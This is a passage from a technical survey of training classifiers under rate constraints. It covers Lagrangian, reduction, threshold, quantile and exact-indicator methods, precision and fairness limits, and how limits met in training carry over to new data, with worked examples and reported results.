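The proofs in both papers require twice-differentiable constraints, which excludes counted rates. The damped update only needs the value of g, so one could use counts there and a proxy to update the parameters. The proofs would no longer apply, and sampling noise would become a bigger problem. With batches of 256 negatives, the rate has a typical error of 2.5 points, as calculated earlier, which the ordinary term in the example above turns into an error of 0.05 in λ. The difference between two independent estimates has a typical error of 3.5 points, and multiplying by ω turns this into an error of 0.14. Averaging the rate over several batches would reduce the noise, but it would also delay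 the response that damping is supposed to speed up.

*Stochastic Augmented Lagrangian Framework with Second-Order Convergence Guarantees for Nonconvex Expectation-Constrained Optimization* (Bollapragada and Kumar, 2026) handles noisy estimates more carefully. The slope of a squared penalty is the product of the constraint's value and its slope. If both are estimated from the same examples, their errors can be correlated and bias the product, so the method draws two independent samples. It also avoids the maximum with zero by adding a variable s ≥ 0 and requiring g + s = 0.

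One of their tests is a Neyman–Pearson problem that limits the false positive rate to 20% on a dataset of emails and 40% on a second dataset. The method converged to within the chosen tolerance of 0.01 on both. But the theory again assumes smooth functions, and the test replaces both error rates with sigmoid averages. The reported constraint errors are therefore calculated from these averages, which can be far from the share of legitimate emails that the filter flags.

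### Turning the constraint into costs

Another approach removes the surrogate from the constraint. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, 400 of them negative, and the goal is to make as few mistakes as possible while keeping the false positive rate under a limit. For a given multiplier λ, each missed positive adds 1/1,000 to the Lagrangian, and each false positive adds 1/1,000 + λ/400. At λ = 0.5, these weights are 0.001 and 0.00225. Minimising the Lagrangian means finding the classifier whose mistakes have the lowest total weight, a task called cost-sensitive classification.

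*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) assumes that a solver for this task is available and calls it repeatedly. In each round, the solver returns a classifier for the current costs, and the algorithm counts that classifier's errors to get its error rates, then uses them to set the next multipliers. With an exact solver, the result is a stochastic classifier with the lowest training error possible within the limits, up to a small tolerance.

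Differences between rates, which are difficult for convex surrogates, are easy to handle here because neither rate needs an upper or lower bound. Suppose the limit is p⁺(P in A) − p⁺(P in B) ≤ 0.02, with 100 positive examples in group A and a multiplier of 0.3. A positive decision on one of those examples adds 0.3/100 = 0.003 to the objective, while a negative decision adds 0.001. The solver should therefore treat the example as a negative one with a weight of 0.002.

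The reductions approach leaves the problem of the missing gradient to its solver. A weighted number of mistakes is as hard to minimise by gradient descent as an unweighted number. In practice the solver might be logistic regression with weighted examples, which minimises a smooth surrogate loss instead. Counts then determine the multipliers while the surrogate determines the parameters, much as with proxy constraints. The main difference is that the reductions approach trains a classifier from start to finish in every round, which is practical for a small linear model but not for a large network.

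*FIFA* (2022) describes two versions, exponentiated gradient and grid search. Exponentiated gradient produces the stochastic classifier. Grid search trains one classifier for each combination of multipliers on a grid and keeps the one with the best trade-off. This gives a single deterministic model, but it is only practical with very few constraints, because ten values for each of three multipliers would require 1,000 training runs.

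### Moving the threshold after training

The simplest method trains the classifier without any constraint and then changes the threshold. For a limit κ on the false positive rate and |N| negative examples, the classifier can make at most r false positives, where r is κ × |N| rounded down. The method therefore places the threshold just above the (r + 1)th highest score among the negative examples.

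With the ten negative scores and a limit of 25%, r is 2 and the third-highest score is −0.2. The threshold can therefore drop from 0 to just above −0.2. For a limit of 15%, r is 1, so the threshold has to rise to just above 0.4. Suppose the dataset also contains ten positive examples with scores 2.5, 1.8, 1.1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, −0.1, −0.4, −1.0 and −1.6:

| Limit | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall |
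|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 25% | just above −0.2 | 20% | 70% |
| 15% | just above 0.4 | 10% | 50% |

Under the 25% limit, the classifier finds one more positive example at the new threshold without adding a false positive. The method doesn't need a surrogate or a multiplier, and if the limit changes, the user only has to look up a new threshold.

Adjusting the threshold is enough to meet a single limit on the false positive rate optimally if the scores rank examples by their true probability of being positive. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other classifier using the same features can then find more positives at the same false positive rate. Tied scores may still need a random decision.

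Hardt and colleagues extend the method to fairness by giving each group its own threshold. Choosing thresholds that give every group the same recall achieves equal opportunity. Equalized odds, a stricter definition that also requires equal false positive rates, may need a random choice between thresholds. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) notes that Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting the true probabilities in this way can produce the best classifier under equalized odds.

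Real models only approximate those probabilities, and training with the constraint can then find a better model. Suppose a classifier can use only one of two medical tests, and the dataset has equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Test 1 reaches its highest accuracy, 90%, at a threshold where it finds 90% of the sick and flags 10% of the healthy. If the threshold is raised so that it flags only 1% of the healthy, it finds only 30% of the sick. Test 2 reaches its highest accuracy, 84.5%, when it finds 70% of the sick and flags 1% of the healthy. Ordinary training selects test 1 because it is more accurate, so adjusting the threshold afterwards to flag at most 1% of the healthy leaves a classifier that finds 30% of the sick. Training under that limit would select test 2 and find 70%. A more flexible model could combine both tests, which would probably shrink the advantage of constrained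 training.

Meeting several limits at once is also difficult with a single threshold. In the business-matching task from the previous section, the classifier needed high recall in each of 16 countries. A threshold low enough for the worst country would produce unnecessary false positives in the others. Separate thresholds would solve this, but only if the system knows the country when it makes a decision. Attributes such as race or gender may be unavailable at that point, or the law may forbid using them. Constrained training uses the attribute to compute rates during training, and the finished model can work without it.

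The twelve procedures that Cotter and colleagues compared did not include an unconstrained model with an adjusted threshold, so their results don't show how much of the improvement a threshold alone could have achieved. For one limit on one error rate, adjusting the threshold is a sensible first step. It can also follow training with proxies, where a small shift can correct a remaining violation or use any slack below the limit. Either way, the adjusted classifier is guaranteed to meet the limit only on the examples used to choose the threshold, and extending the guarantee to new data requires an additional margin.

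### The methods side by side

The costs in the table are relative to one ordinary training run.

| Method | What the user sets | Does it aim at the true rate? | Cost | What theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | A weight for each constraint | Only if the user counts errors after each run and changes the weight | One run for each weight tried | A suitable weight exists if the problem is convex |
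| Quadratic penalty on violations | The limit and a schedule of growing weights | No, it limits a surrogate | Several stages, each continuing from the last | Approaches a solution for smooth constraints, under further conditions |
| Extended log barrier | The limit, a starting value of t and its growth | No, it limits a surrogate | Several stages, with up to 5% extra time | For one constraint in a convex problem, a feasible solution has a loss within 1/t of the best |
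| Relaxed Lagrangian | The limit and a step size for the multipliers | No, it limits a surrogate | One run, often with a few percent extra time | In convex problems, meets the surrogate's limit, which may be stricter than the true one |
| Augmented Lagrangian or damped multipliers | The limit, a step size and the amount of damping | Only if counts update the multipliers, which the proofs do not cover | About the same as the relaxed Lagrangian | Can converge to a single solution for twice-differentiable constraints |
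| Proxy constraints | The limit, a step size and a proxy | Yes | One run, plus storage for saved models | For the full proxy-Lagrangian with a convex loss and proxies, a mixture meets the limits on average on the training data |
| Reduction to cost-sensitive classification | The limit and a solver | Yes | One full run per round | With an exact solver, a stochastic classifier with the lowest training error under the limits |
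| Threshold adjustment | The limit | Yes | One run and a sort | Meets a false positive limit on the data used; gives the best recall if the scores rank examples correctly |

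## Ratios, fixed operating points and rankings

Some of the most common targets can't be written as weighted sums of rates, because they involve ratios of counts or a threshold that depends on the scores. For example, a bank that checks flagged transactions by hand cares about precision, the share of positive decisions that are correct. A search engine should place relevant results near the top of a list.

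### Precision as a linear constraint

Although precision is a ratio, a lower limit on it is linear in the counts. Start from TP / (TP + FP) ≥ κ, multiply both sides by the number of positive decisions, and collect the terms:

κ FP − (1 − κ) TP ≤ 0

Dividing by the size of the dataset turns the two counts into weighted versions of p⁺(N) and p⁺(P), so this is an ordinary rate constraint with a limit of zero.

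Suppose a classifier makes 100 positive decisions, 80 of them true positives and 20 false positives, so its precision is 80%. With κ = 0.8, the left-hand side is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0, so the classifier is at the limit. With κ = 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10, which violates the constraint.

The size of that violation does not reveal how much precision is missing. The left-hand side equals (κ − precision) × (TP + FP), so the shortfall in precision is the violation divided by the number of positive decisions. Very different classifiers can have the same violation under a 90% limit:

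| True positives | False positives | Precision | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 890 | 110 | 89% | 10 |
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 10 |
| 8 | 12 | 40% | 10 |

In a dataset of 10,000 examples, the violation is 0.1% of the dataset in every row. The proxy-Lagrangian's theorem bounds violations of the linear form, so its guarantee on precision is weaker when the classifier flags fewer examples. The multiplier rises equally fast in all three cases, even though the third classifier is far worse. A classifier that flags nothing meets the limit, because 0 ≤ 0, so the training objective has to reward recall.

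The multiplier update only needs a value, so it could use either the linear form or the shortfall in precision itself. The linear form avoids two problems with precision, which is undefined in a batch with no positive decisions and gives a biased estimate when averaged over small batches.

In *Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives* (2016), Eban, Schain and colleagues trained models on this linear form, using hinges to bound false positives from above and true positives from below. On the ten negative and ten positive scores from the previous section, the classifier has 2 false positives and 6 true positives, so its precision is 75%. The hinge bounds are 5.4 and 1.7, which would make the precision only 24%. With a minimum precision of 70%, the true linear form is −0.4 and the hinge version is +3.27. Eban and colleagues used the hinge version to update both the model and the multiplier,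 so the multiplier would rise here even though the classifier meets the limit. With a proxy constraint, the multiplier's update would use the true value, so the multiplier would fall.

A fixed multiplier λ turns the objective into a weighted classification problem, as in the reductions approach. The hinge loss is weighted by 1 + λ on each positive example and by λκ/(1 − κ) on each negative example. At κ = 0.9 and λ = 1, these weights are 2 and 9. Eban and colleagues point out that this supports the common practice of reweighting classes to reach a desired precision.

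### A third player for non-linear functions

The same rearrangement works for a limit on the F-measure (or F1 score), which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Requiring it to be at least κ gives κ(FP + FN) − 2(1 − κ)TP ≤ 0. The rearrangement fails when a constraint compares two ratios, such as the precision in two groups, because clearing the denominators multiplies counts by each other. It also fails for measures like the G-mean, which is the square root of the product of recall and the true negative rate.

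Putting surrogates directly into such a function can make it meaningless. The hinge's lower bound on recall for the ten positive scores is 0.17. Lowering the worst score from −1.6 to −6 changes no decisions, but it lowers the bound to −0.27. The G-mean would then require the square root of a negative number.

Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta (2019), in *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium*, avoid this by separating the rates from the function. To minimise ψ(R₁, …, R_K), where each R is a rate, they introduce an auxiliary variable ξ for each rate and solve

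minimise ψ(ξ₁, …, ξ_K) subject to Rₖ(θ) ≤ ξₖ for every k

The Lagrangian is ψ(ξ) + Σ λₖ(Rₖ(θ) − ξₖ), and three players work on it:

- The first chooses ξ to minimise ψ(ξ) − Σ λₖξₖ. This involves only a few numbers and no model, and often has an exact solution.
- The model player takes a gradient step on Σ λₖR̃ₖ(θ), where R̃ₖ is a surrogate for the rate.
- The multiplier player changes each λₖ in proportion to Rₖ(θ) − ξₖ, using the true rate.

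Surrogates therefore enter only the model player's update, as in the two-player method, and ψ never receives a surrogate's value.

For example, let ψ be the square of the false positive rate plus the square of the false negative rate. On the twenty scores, these rates are 20% and 40%. The first player's best choice is ξₖ = λₖ/2. If both multipliers are 0.5, both auxiliary variables are therefore 0.25. With a step size of 1, the multipliers become 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.25 = 0.45 and 0.5 + 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.65. If the rates stayed the same, the multipliers would settle at 0.4 and 0.8, the slopes of the two squares at those rates. The model player would then weight the false negative rate twice as heavily as the false positive rate.

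A constraint φ(R₁, …, R_K) ≤ 0 works the same way, with φ applied to the auxiliary variables and one more multiplier for φ. Narasimhan and colleagues prove convergence when φ and the surrogates are convex. For a given number of steps T, tightening the bound on the loss loosens the bound on the violation. If both bounds shrink at the same rate, they do so in proportion to T^(−1/4), so making them ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many steps.

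This result also covers the simple proxy variant, for which Cotter and colleagues had given no guarantee. The guarantee applies to a mixture of all the models from training, with the multipliers capped at a value that grows with the number of steps. The convergence rate is slower than the proxy-Lagrangian's, and the proof still does not cover neural networks.

In the main experiment, the share of each group that a linear classifier labelled positive had to be close to the share of positives in the whole dataset. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measured the mismatch. It is zero for a perfect match and grows faster than the gap between the two shares. If 30% of the data is positive, labelling 25% of a group positive gives a divergence of 0.006, and labelling 10% positive gives 0.15. The error rate could be at most 1.1 times that of an unconstrained classifier. The table shows the total divergence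 on test data, followed by the error rate as a multiple of the unconstrained one.

| Dataset | Unconstrained | Surrogates in both updates | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.115 / 1.00 | 0.009 / 1.03 | 0.000 / 1.03 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.224 / 1.00 | 0.158 / 1.11 | 0.094 / 1.11 |
| Law School | 0.199 / 1.00 | 0.040 / 1.09 | 0.054 / 1.12 |
| Adult | 0.114 / 1.00 | 0.071 / 1.03 | 0.014 / 1.10 |
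| Wikipedia comments | 0.175 / 1.00 | 0.083 / 1.18 | 0.133 / 1.09 |
| Business matching | 0.014 / 1.00 | 0.007 / 1.03 | 0.007 / 1.07 |

The three-player method was clearly better on COMPAS and Communities & Crime but clearly worse on Law School. On Adult, it used nearly all of the permitted extra error to reduce the divergence. On the Wikipedia comments, the other method had a lower divergence but exceeded the error limit.

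Differences of ratios are harder because they are not convex in the rates. Narasimhan and colleagues offer two heuristics, neither of which has a convergence guarantee. One gives each numerator and denominator its own auxiliary variable. The other replaces a ratio a/b with the minimum over u of u²b − 2u√(b − a) + 1, which equals a/b but contains no division.

They tested both heuristics by maximising the overall F-measure while requiring a protected group's F-measure to be no more than 0.01 below everyone else's. On the Wikipedia comments, the second heuristic reduced the violation from 0.19 to 0.02, but the overall F-measure fell from 0.968 to 0.829. On Communities & Crime, the violation grew from 0.07 to 0.12. The business data was the only dataset where either heuristic met the limit on the test set.

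### Fixed operating points and areas under curves

Many applications fix one rate and improve another, for example by maximising precision at a recall of 95%. The pair of rates at a particular threshold is called an operating point. The most accurate model may not be the best one at the required operating point. In a two-dimensional example by Eban and colleagues, the most accurate straight boundary has a precision of 50% at 95% recall, while a boundary with a different slope reaches about 65%.

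If nobody has chosen an operating point, people often judge a model by the area under a curve, which averages performance over many operating points. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. On the twenty scores, recall is 50%, 70% and 80% at false positive rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The average recall, 67%, is a rough estimate of the area under the ROC curve over that range, rescaled so that a perfect classifier gets 100%.

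Eban and colleagues turn the area under the precision-recall curve into a sum of this kind. They choose a series of precision levels and maximise the average recall across them. Each level has its own threshold and multiplier, but all share one scoring model. Restricting the levels to a range gives a partial area, which is useful when only very high precision matters. Mini-batch training works as usual, whereas each gradient step of an earlier method by Joachims generally took time proportional to the square of the number of examples.

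### Thresholds that move with the model

With a single operating point, the constraint can be removed. In the previous section, the threshold for a limit on false positives was just above a particular negative score, such as the second-highest of the ten for a limit of 15%. Mackey, Luo and Eban (2018) build this rule into training in *Constrained Classification and Ranking via Quantiles*. They write the threshold as a quantile of the model's scores and substitute it into the objective, which leaves an unconstrained problem.

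This helps because a quantile, unlike a count, has a useful slope. The second-highest negative score, 0.4, moves smoothly as the parameters change. In a finite sample, however, the quantile's slope comes from a single example. In a batch of 512 negatives with a 1% limit, that is the example with the sixth-highest score. Averaging several neighbouring scores gives a steadier estimate.

Kumar, Narasimhan and Cotter (2021), in *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives*, find the slope of the threshold without a formula for the threshold itself. Let f̃(θ,t) be a smooth objective, such as a surrogate for the false negative rate at threshold t, and let g̃(θ,t) = 0 be a smooth version of the requirement that the false positive rate equal β. Near a point that satisfies this equation, the implicit function theorem says that there is a function t(θ) that keeps satisfying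 it as θ changes, provided that g̃ has a nonzero slope with respect to t. Since g̃(θ,t(θ)) stays at zero, its total derivative is zero:

∂g̃/∂θ + (∂g̃/∂t) × t′(θ) = 0

Solving for the slope of the threshold gives

t′(θ) = − (∂g̃/∂θ) / (∂g̃/∂t)

and the gradient for training the model is

∂f̃/∂θ + (∂f̃/∂t) × t′(θ)

The formula has a simple meaning when g̃ uses sigmoids. Let wᵢ be the slope of the sigmoid for negative example i, which is largest for scores near the threshold, and let sᵢ′ be the rate at which that example's score changes with θ. Then ∂g̃/∂θ is the average of wᵢsᵢ′, and ∂g̃/∂t is minus the average of wᵢ, so

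t′(θ) = Σ wᵢsᵢ′ / Σ wᵢ

The threshold therefore moves at the weighted average speed of the negative scores around it. If two negatives share all the weight equally and their scores rise by 1 and 3 per unit of θ, the threshold rises by 2. A positive example whose score rises by 1.5 then falls by 0.5 relative to the threshold, although a loss that ignored the threshold would decrease.

The formula is only accurate for small steps, so the threshold drifts from the value that gives the required rate. Kumar and colleagues correct it at regular intervals by counting. In one experiment they did this every 1,000 steps, using ten batches of 512 images. If half of those images are negative, a 1% limit means setting the threshold from only about 26 false positives.

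That experiment used six-layer networks trained to recognise attributes in the CelebA photographs. The table shows the percentage of positives missed at two false positive rates, averaged over five runs. The TFCO results, from the Google library described earlier, are for training with proxy constraints.

| Attribute and false positive rate | Ordinary training | TFCO | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
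| Wearing lipstick, 1% | 44.0 | 42.6 | 37.5 |
| Wearing lipstick, 10% | 6.6 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Smiling, 1% | 37.4 | 35.9 | 33.7 |
| Smiling, 10% | 11.8 | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| Brown hair, 1% | 80.8 | 77.2 | 76.3 |
| Brown hair, 10% | 35.9 | 29.9 | 30.0 |

Across eight attributes and four false positive rates, the implicit threshold missed fewer positives than TFCO in 29 of 32 comparisons, and the differences in the other three were small. Part of the advantage may come from the surrogate, because Kumar and colleagues tuned its sharpness for their own method but used the library's standard cross-entropy surrogate for TFCO.

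TFCO was less reliable when the target was a partial area under the ROC curve, which required ten constraints. Averaged over the eight attributes, it did worse than ordinary training in three of the five ranges tested. For the smiling attribute, with false positive rates up to 5%, TFCO scored 65.0, ordinary training 83.5 and the implicit method 84.8. The implicit method was about five times as fast as TFCO on a task with ten constraints, but TFCO was 1.3 times as fast with one.

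The method needs a threshold that can satisfy each constraint, so it does not apply to a classifier with 16 recall limits and only one threshold. Multipliers can handle that case.

Implicit thresholds could be well suited to search results, which are often measured by precision at K, the share of the top K results that are relevant. Each query needs its own threshold to select K results, so a Lagrangian method would need a multiplier for every query in the training set. Implicit thresholds would not need these multipliers, but Kumar and colleagues left this extension to future work.

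### Replacing the indicator exactly

All of these methods still use a surrogate somewhere. Peng and colleagues instead replace each indicator with a continuous condition that has the same solutions. For an example with score s, they introduce a variable z between 0 and 1 and require

z = min(1, max(0, z + s))

If s is 0.3, the only solution is z = 1. For example, z = 0.5 fails because it gives 0.8 on the right-hand side, and z = 0 fails because it gives 0.3. If s is −0.2, the only solution is z = 0. So z equals the indicator whenever s is nonzero, and a limit on precision becomes a linear constraint on the z values.

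This helps because the condition has a slope when it does not hold. For a positive example, Peng and colleagues only require z to be no larger than the right-hand side, since counting too few true positives cannot make a bad classifier look acceptable. With s = −0.2 and z = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.3 and the violation is 0.2, the distance from the score to the threshold. Training can reduce it by raising the score. With s = −0.4 and z = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0 and no longer depends on the score, so gradient descent only lowers z. Positives far below the threshold therefore stop influencing the model, whereas a hinge would give them the same slope as any other missed example.

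A score of exactly 0 is a loophole, because every z then satisfies the condition. To close it, Peng and colleagues add a term that pushes the model's outputs away from the threshold. When they removed this term, training precision on an X-ray dataset fell to 51.8%, below the required minimum of 90%.

A penalty proportional to the violation enforces the conditions. Its slope does not shrink with the violation, as a quadratic penalty's does, so a large but finite weight can be enough. Training runs for up to 50 rounds with increasing weights. Any solution that satisfies all the conditions, with no score at 0, also satisfies the true limit on the training data. The theory does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the best such solution.

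The reformulation adds one variable and one condition per training example, or 227,845 of each for the largest dataset tested. This adds little computation compared with running the network, and the computing time grows in the same way as for a smoothed version with the same solver. Every step uses the full dataset, which is a bigger limitation because it prevents the current method from scaling to very large datasets.

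To measure how much the exact conditions help, Peng and colleagues replaced them with a sigmoid and kept the same solver. They compared the two versions on detecting abnormalities in the X-rays and adverse drug reactions in sentences from medical reports. Both versions met the limit in all four training tasks.

| Task, on training data | Sigmoid | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays: recall, with precision at least 90% | 23.3% | 40.1% |
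| Sentences: recall, with precision at least 90% | 77.2% | 80.3% |
| X-rays: precision, with recall at least 90% | 9.3% | 15.2% |
| Sentences: precision, with recall at least 90% | 75.5% | 69.7% |

The exact version did better in three of the four comparisons, with the largest gains on the X-rays, where only 6% of the training examples are positive.

Peng and colleagues also report that TFCO failed to reach 90% precision on any of their four datasets, even after they adjusted the threshold. They suspect that Lagrangian methods are the cause. On the X-rays, TFCO had a training precision of 7.4%, compared with 91.1% for the sigmoid version and 90.5% for the exact one. Since the sigmoid version also met the limit, the exact conditions cannot explain most of that difference. The solver probably explains more of it, and the exact conditions then increase the recall possible within the limit.

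## Whether a rate met in training holds on new data

The methods so far all measure error rates on a fixed set of examples, but a limit is meant to control errors on examples that arrive later. Chance alone makes the later rate differ from the measured one. Training also tends to make the later rate worse than the measured one, and the new examples may come from a different population.

### How precisely a sample measures a rate

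Suppose a classifier's true rate is p, and n independent examples measure it. The typical size of the error, called the standard error, is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

In the larger Adult study by Cotter and colleagues, the recall constraint for Black people depended on 345 high earners in the training data, 42 in the validation data and 179 in the test data. If the true recall is 90%, the standard errors are 1.6, 4.6 and 2.2 percentage points, so a measured recall of 85% or 95% on the validation data would not be unusual.

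Measuring a low rate takes more data because the error has to be small compared with the rate. Measuring a 1% false positive rate with a standard error of 0.2 points takes 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002², or about 2,500 negative examples. Halving the standard error takes four times as many.

When a constraint compares two groups, most of the sampling error comes from the smaller group. If both groups have a true rate of 50%, the gap measured on 500 people from each has a standard error of 3.2 points. With 900 people from one group and 100 from the other, the standard error is 5.3 points. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) derives bounds on the difference between training and test fairness. These bounds also grow with group imbalance, and the paper suggests balancing the groups in the training data.

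A model that is exactly at a limit in training has roughly an even chance of exceeding it on a new sample, and with more limits it is more likely to exceed at least one. If it is exactly at 16 limits, one for each of 16 countries, the chance that it meets all of them on new data is about 1 in 65,000.

### Why training makes it worse

The standard error applies to a model chosen without using the sample. Training uses the sample to search for parameters that bring the measured rate under the limit, and a low measured rate can come from a good model or from luck.

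If 100 models all have a true false positive rate of 25% and make unrelated mistakes, their measured rates on 100 negative examples will have a standard error of 4.3 points, and the lowest will typically be about 14%. A search for a model under a 15% limit would pick that one, but its rate on new data would be 25%. Gradient descent passes through thousands of closely related models, so the calculation is different, but the measured rate is still biased low. A model flexible enough to memorise its training examples can meet any limit on them.

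Constraints that use hinge losses often leave an accidental margin between the training rate and the limit, which can hide overfitting. With proxy constraints, the training rate can settle right at the limit, so even a small amount of overfitting causes a violation on new data.

Overfitting affects smooth constraints too. In an income prediction task with data from Virginia, Kliachkin and colleagues constrained the model's loss across groups defined by marital status. The model trained with a penalty met all the constraints on the training data but eventually violated one on the test data.

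### Giving the two players different data

People usually choose settings such as the learning rate on a validation set that the model's parameters never see. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, treat the multipliers in the same way. They split the labelled data at random into two parts and change the proxy-Lagrangian as follows:

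1. The model player updates θ using the loss and the proxy constraints on the training part.
2. The multiplier player counts errors on the validation part and updates λ using the original constraints.
3. After training, the linear program that shrinks the mixture takes the losses from the training part and the error rates from the validation part.

The validation examples therefore affect the model only through the constraint weights. With three constraints, there are three weights to adjust, however many parameters the model has.

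The cleanest theorem uses an idealised optimiser and rounds λ to the nearest point on a finite grid. Each grid point leads to one model, which depends only on the training part, so the validation data can do no more than choose from a list that was fixed in advance. The average violation of the final mixture on new data is then at most

ε/λ̄₁ + G

where λ̄₁ is the average weight on the loss, as before, and ε measures how far the multiplier player is from its best play. With probability 1 − δ, the term for sampling error satisfies

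G < B √( (m ln(10C/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of validation examples, m is the number of constraints, B is the range of a constraint's value on one example, and C is the largest possible value of the loss or a proxy. G does not depend on the size of the model. The corresponding bound for training on a single dataset includes a measure of the model's capacity to fit noise, which can be very large for a neural network.

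The bound is still loose. With one constraint, 10,000 validation examples, B = 1, C = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, G is 2.5 percentage points. With 16 constraints it is 8.8 points.

The model's complexity still affects both the bound on the loss and λ̄₁, which may be close to zero if the model overfits badly. The theorem therefore ensures that violations on new data are close to those on the validation data, but a complex model may fail to meet the limits on the validation data.

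Cotter and colleagues have a second theorem for gradient descent, but its bound on G assumes that the original constraints change gradually with θ, and counted rates do not. Their experiments use simpler versions without guarantees.

### What the split gains and costs

Cotter and colleagues designed their first experiment to produce overfitting. They drew 1,000 points from two overlapping Gaussian distributions and described each point by its similarity to 1,000 other points. The classifier had to tell the two distributions apart with a recall of at least 97%. They tried a linear model and networks with 5, 10 and 100 hidden units. Using two datasets consistently brought the test recall closer to the target but slightly lowered accuracy. It helped the largest network most.

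They then tested the method on four real datasets. The one-dataset versions used all the training data for both players, while the two-dataset versions gave each player half. Each entry in the table is the test error in percent followed by the largest violation in percentage points, averaged over 100 runs.

| Dataset | Unconstrained | Proxy-Lagrangian, one dataset | Proxy-Lagrangian, two datasets | Simple variant, one dataset | Simple variant, two datasets |
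|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities & Crime | 14.2 / 30.0 | 17.3 / 2.2 | 19.9 / −0.8 | 18.1 / 0.1 | 19.5 / −1.2 |
| Business Entity Resolution | 15.6 / 27.8 | 22.2 / 7.3 | 22.1 / 7.2 | 23.2 / 4.2 | 26.7 / 4.1 |
| Adult | 15.6 / 7.5 | 15.6 / 1.1 | 16.9 / 0.5 | 15.6 / 1.3 | 16.5 / 0.8 |
| COMPAS | 35.3 / 4.6 | 35.3 / 3.8 | 37.8 / 0.4 | 34.9 / 2.9 | 37.8 / 0.6 |

The split reduced the violation on three of the datasets and eliminated it on Communities & Crime. It made almost no difference on Business Entity Resolution. Much of the problem there was meeting the limits in the first place, since the proxy-Lagrangian's mixture already violated one by 4.0 points on the validation half.

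The higher error rates come from training the parameters on half as much data. On COMPAS, the two-dataset proxy-Lagrangian had an error of 15.4% on its training half and 37.8% on the test set. With one dataset, the figures were 21.6% and 35.3%. So the split protected the constraint from overfitting but made the loss overfit more. (The networks for Adult and COMPAS were deliberately larger than necessary, to make overfitting visible.)

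The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of training on all the data with a slightly stricter limit. On Adult, the split reduced accuracy by 1.3 points and the violation by 0.6 points. A stricter limit might have reduced the violation by as much with a smaller loss of accuracy.

### Choosing the slack

Slack is a margin built into a constraint's limit. It can make the limit looser, for example by allowing one group's recall to be five percentage points below the overall figure in a fairness constraint. Slack meant to help a limit hold on new data has to make the limit stricter during training.

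A reasonable starting point is a multiple of the standard error. An estimate that is 1.645 standard errors below the limit leaves about a 5% chance that the true rate is above it. This table applies the calculation to a limit of 1% false positives:

| Held-out negatives | Standard error at 1% | Slack | Rate to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 points | 0.16 points | 0.84% |
| 1,000 | 0.31 points | 0.52 points | 0.48% |
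| 100 | 0.99 points | 1.64 points | impossible |

Making no mistakes on 100 negatives doesn't show that a classifier's true false positive rate is below 1%, because a classifier with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of the same result. Dividing a 5% risk of error equally among 16 limits raises the required margin from 1.645 to about 2.7 standard errors.

This calculation covers only sampling error, and only on examples that played no part in training. One way to allow for overfitting as well is to train once at the nominal limit, measure how much higher the rate is on the validation data, and train again with the limit lowered by that amount. If a model trained to 5% has a validation rate of 6.1%, the new limit would be 3.9%. Each use of the validation data, whether to set λ, choose the slack or pick a saved model, makes the error rates measured on it a little too low, so the final check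 needs a third set of examples.

### Limits that hold with high probability

The two-dataset theorem allows a small violation. Someone who has promised a false positive rate of at most 5% may want a stronger guarantee, such as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 5%.

Adjusting the threshold in the usual way doesn't ensure that a limit met in training holds on new data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points and set the threshold on each so that at most 5% of its negatives were false positives. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true rate of false positives below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation did no better.

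Their remedy sets aside n negative examples that play no part in training and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. It then places the threshold at the k-th score, so that only higher scores count as positive. Let α be the limit, and let c be the score that exactly a share α of all negatives exceed. The classifier breaks the limit only if its threshold is below c, which requires at least k of the n scores to be below c. Each score is below c with probability 1 − α, so the chance of breaking the limit is at most

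v(k) = Σ C(n,j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n. The rule picks the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, the accepted risk.

Take the ten negative scores from earlier, now as held-out examples, with a limit of 25%. Plain threshold adjustment allowed two false positives, which corresponds to k = 8:

| Threshold at | False positives among the ten | Chance that the true rate exceeds 25% |
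|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (k = 8) | 2 | 53% |
| 0.4 (k = 9) | 1 | 24% |
| 1.5 (k = 10) | 0 | 5.6% |

Ten examples are too few, because even the strictest threshold leaves a risk slightly above 5%. The smallest workable n is log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the limit on the rate and δ is the accepted risk. With δ = 0.05, n is 11 for a limit of 25%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%.

Small samples also lower recall. The next table shows the results of applying the rule, with a 5% limit and a 5% risk, to the two bell curves in the simulation by Tong and colleagues. A threshold with an actual false positive rate of exactly 5% would have a recall of 64%.

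| Held-out negatives | False positives allowed | Expected true rate | Recall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.7% | 45% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 463 | 4.6% | 63% |

With 10,000 negatives, the rule needs a slack of 0.4 points, compared with 2.5 points for the two-dataset bound with the same number of validation examples. It can be this precise because it chooses a single number after training. The guarantee applies to any model that produces scores, and it requires no minimum number of training examples, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes.

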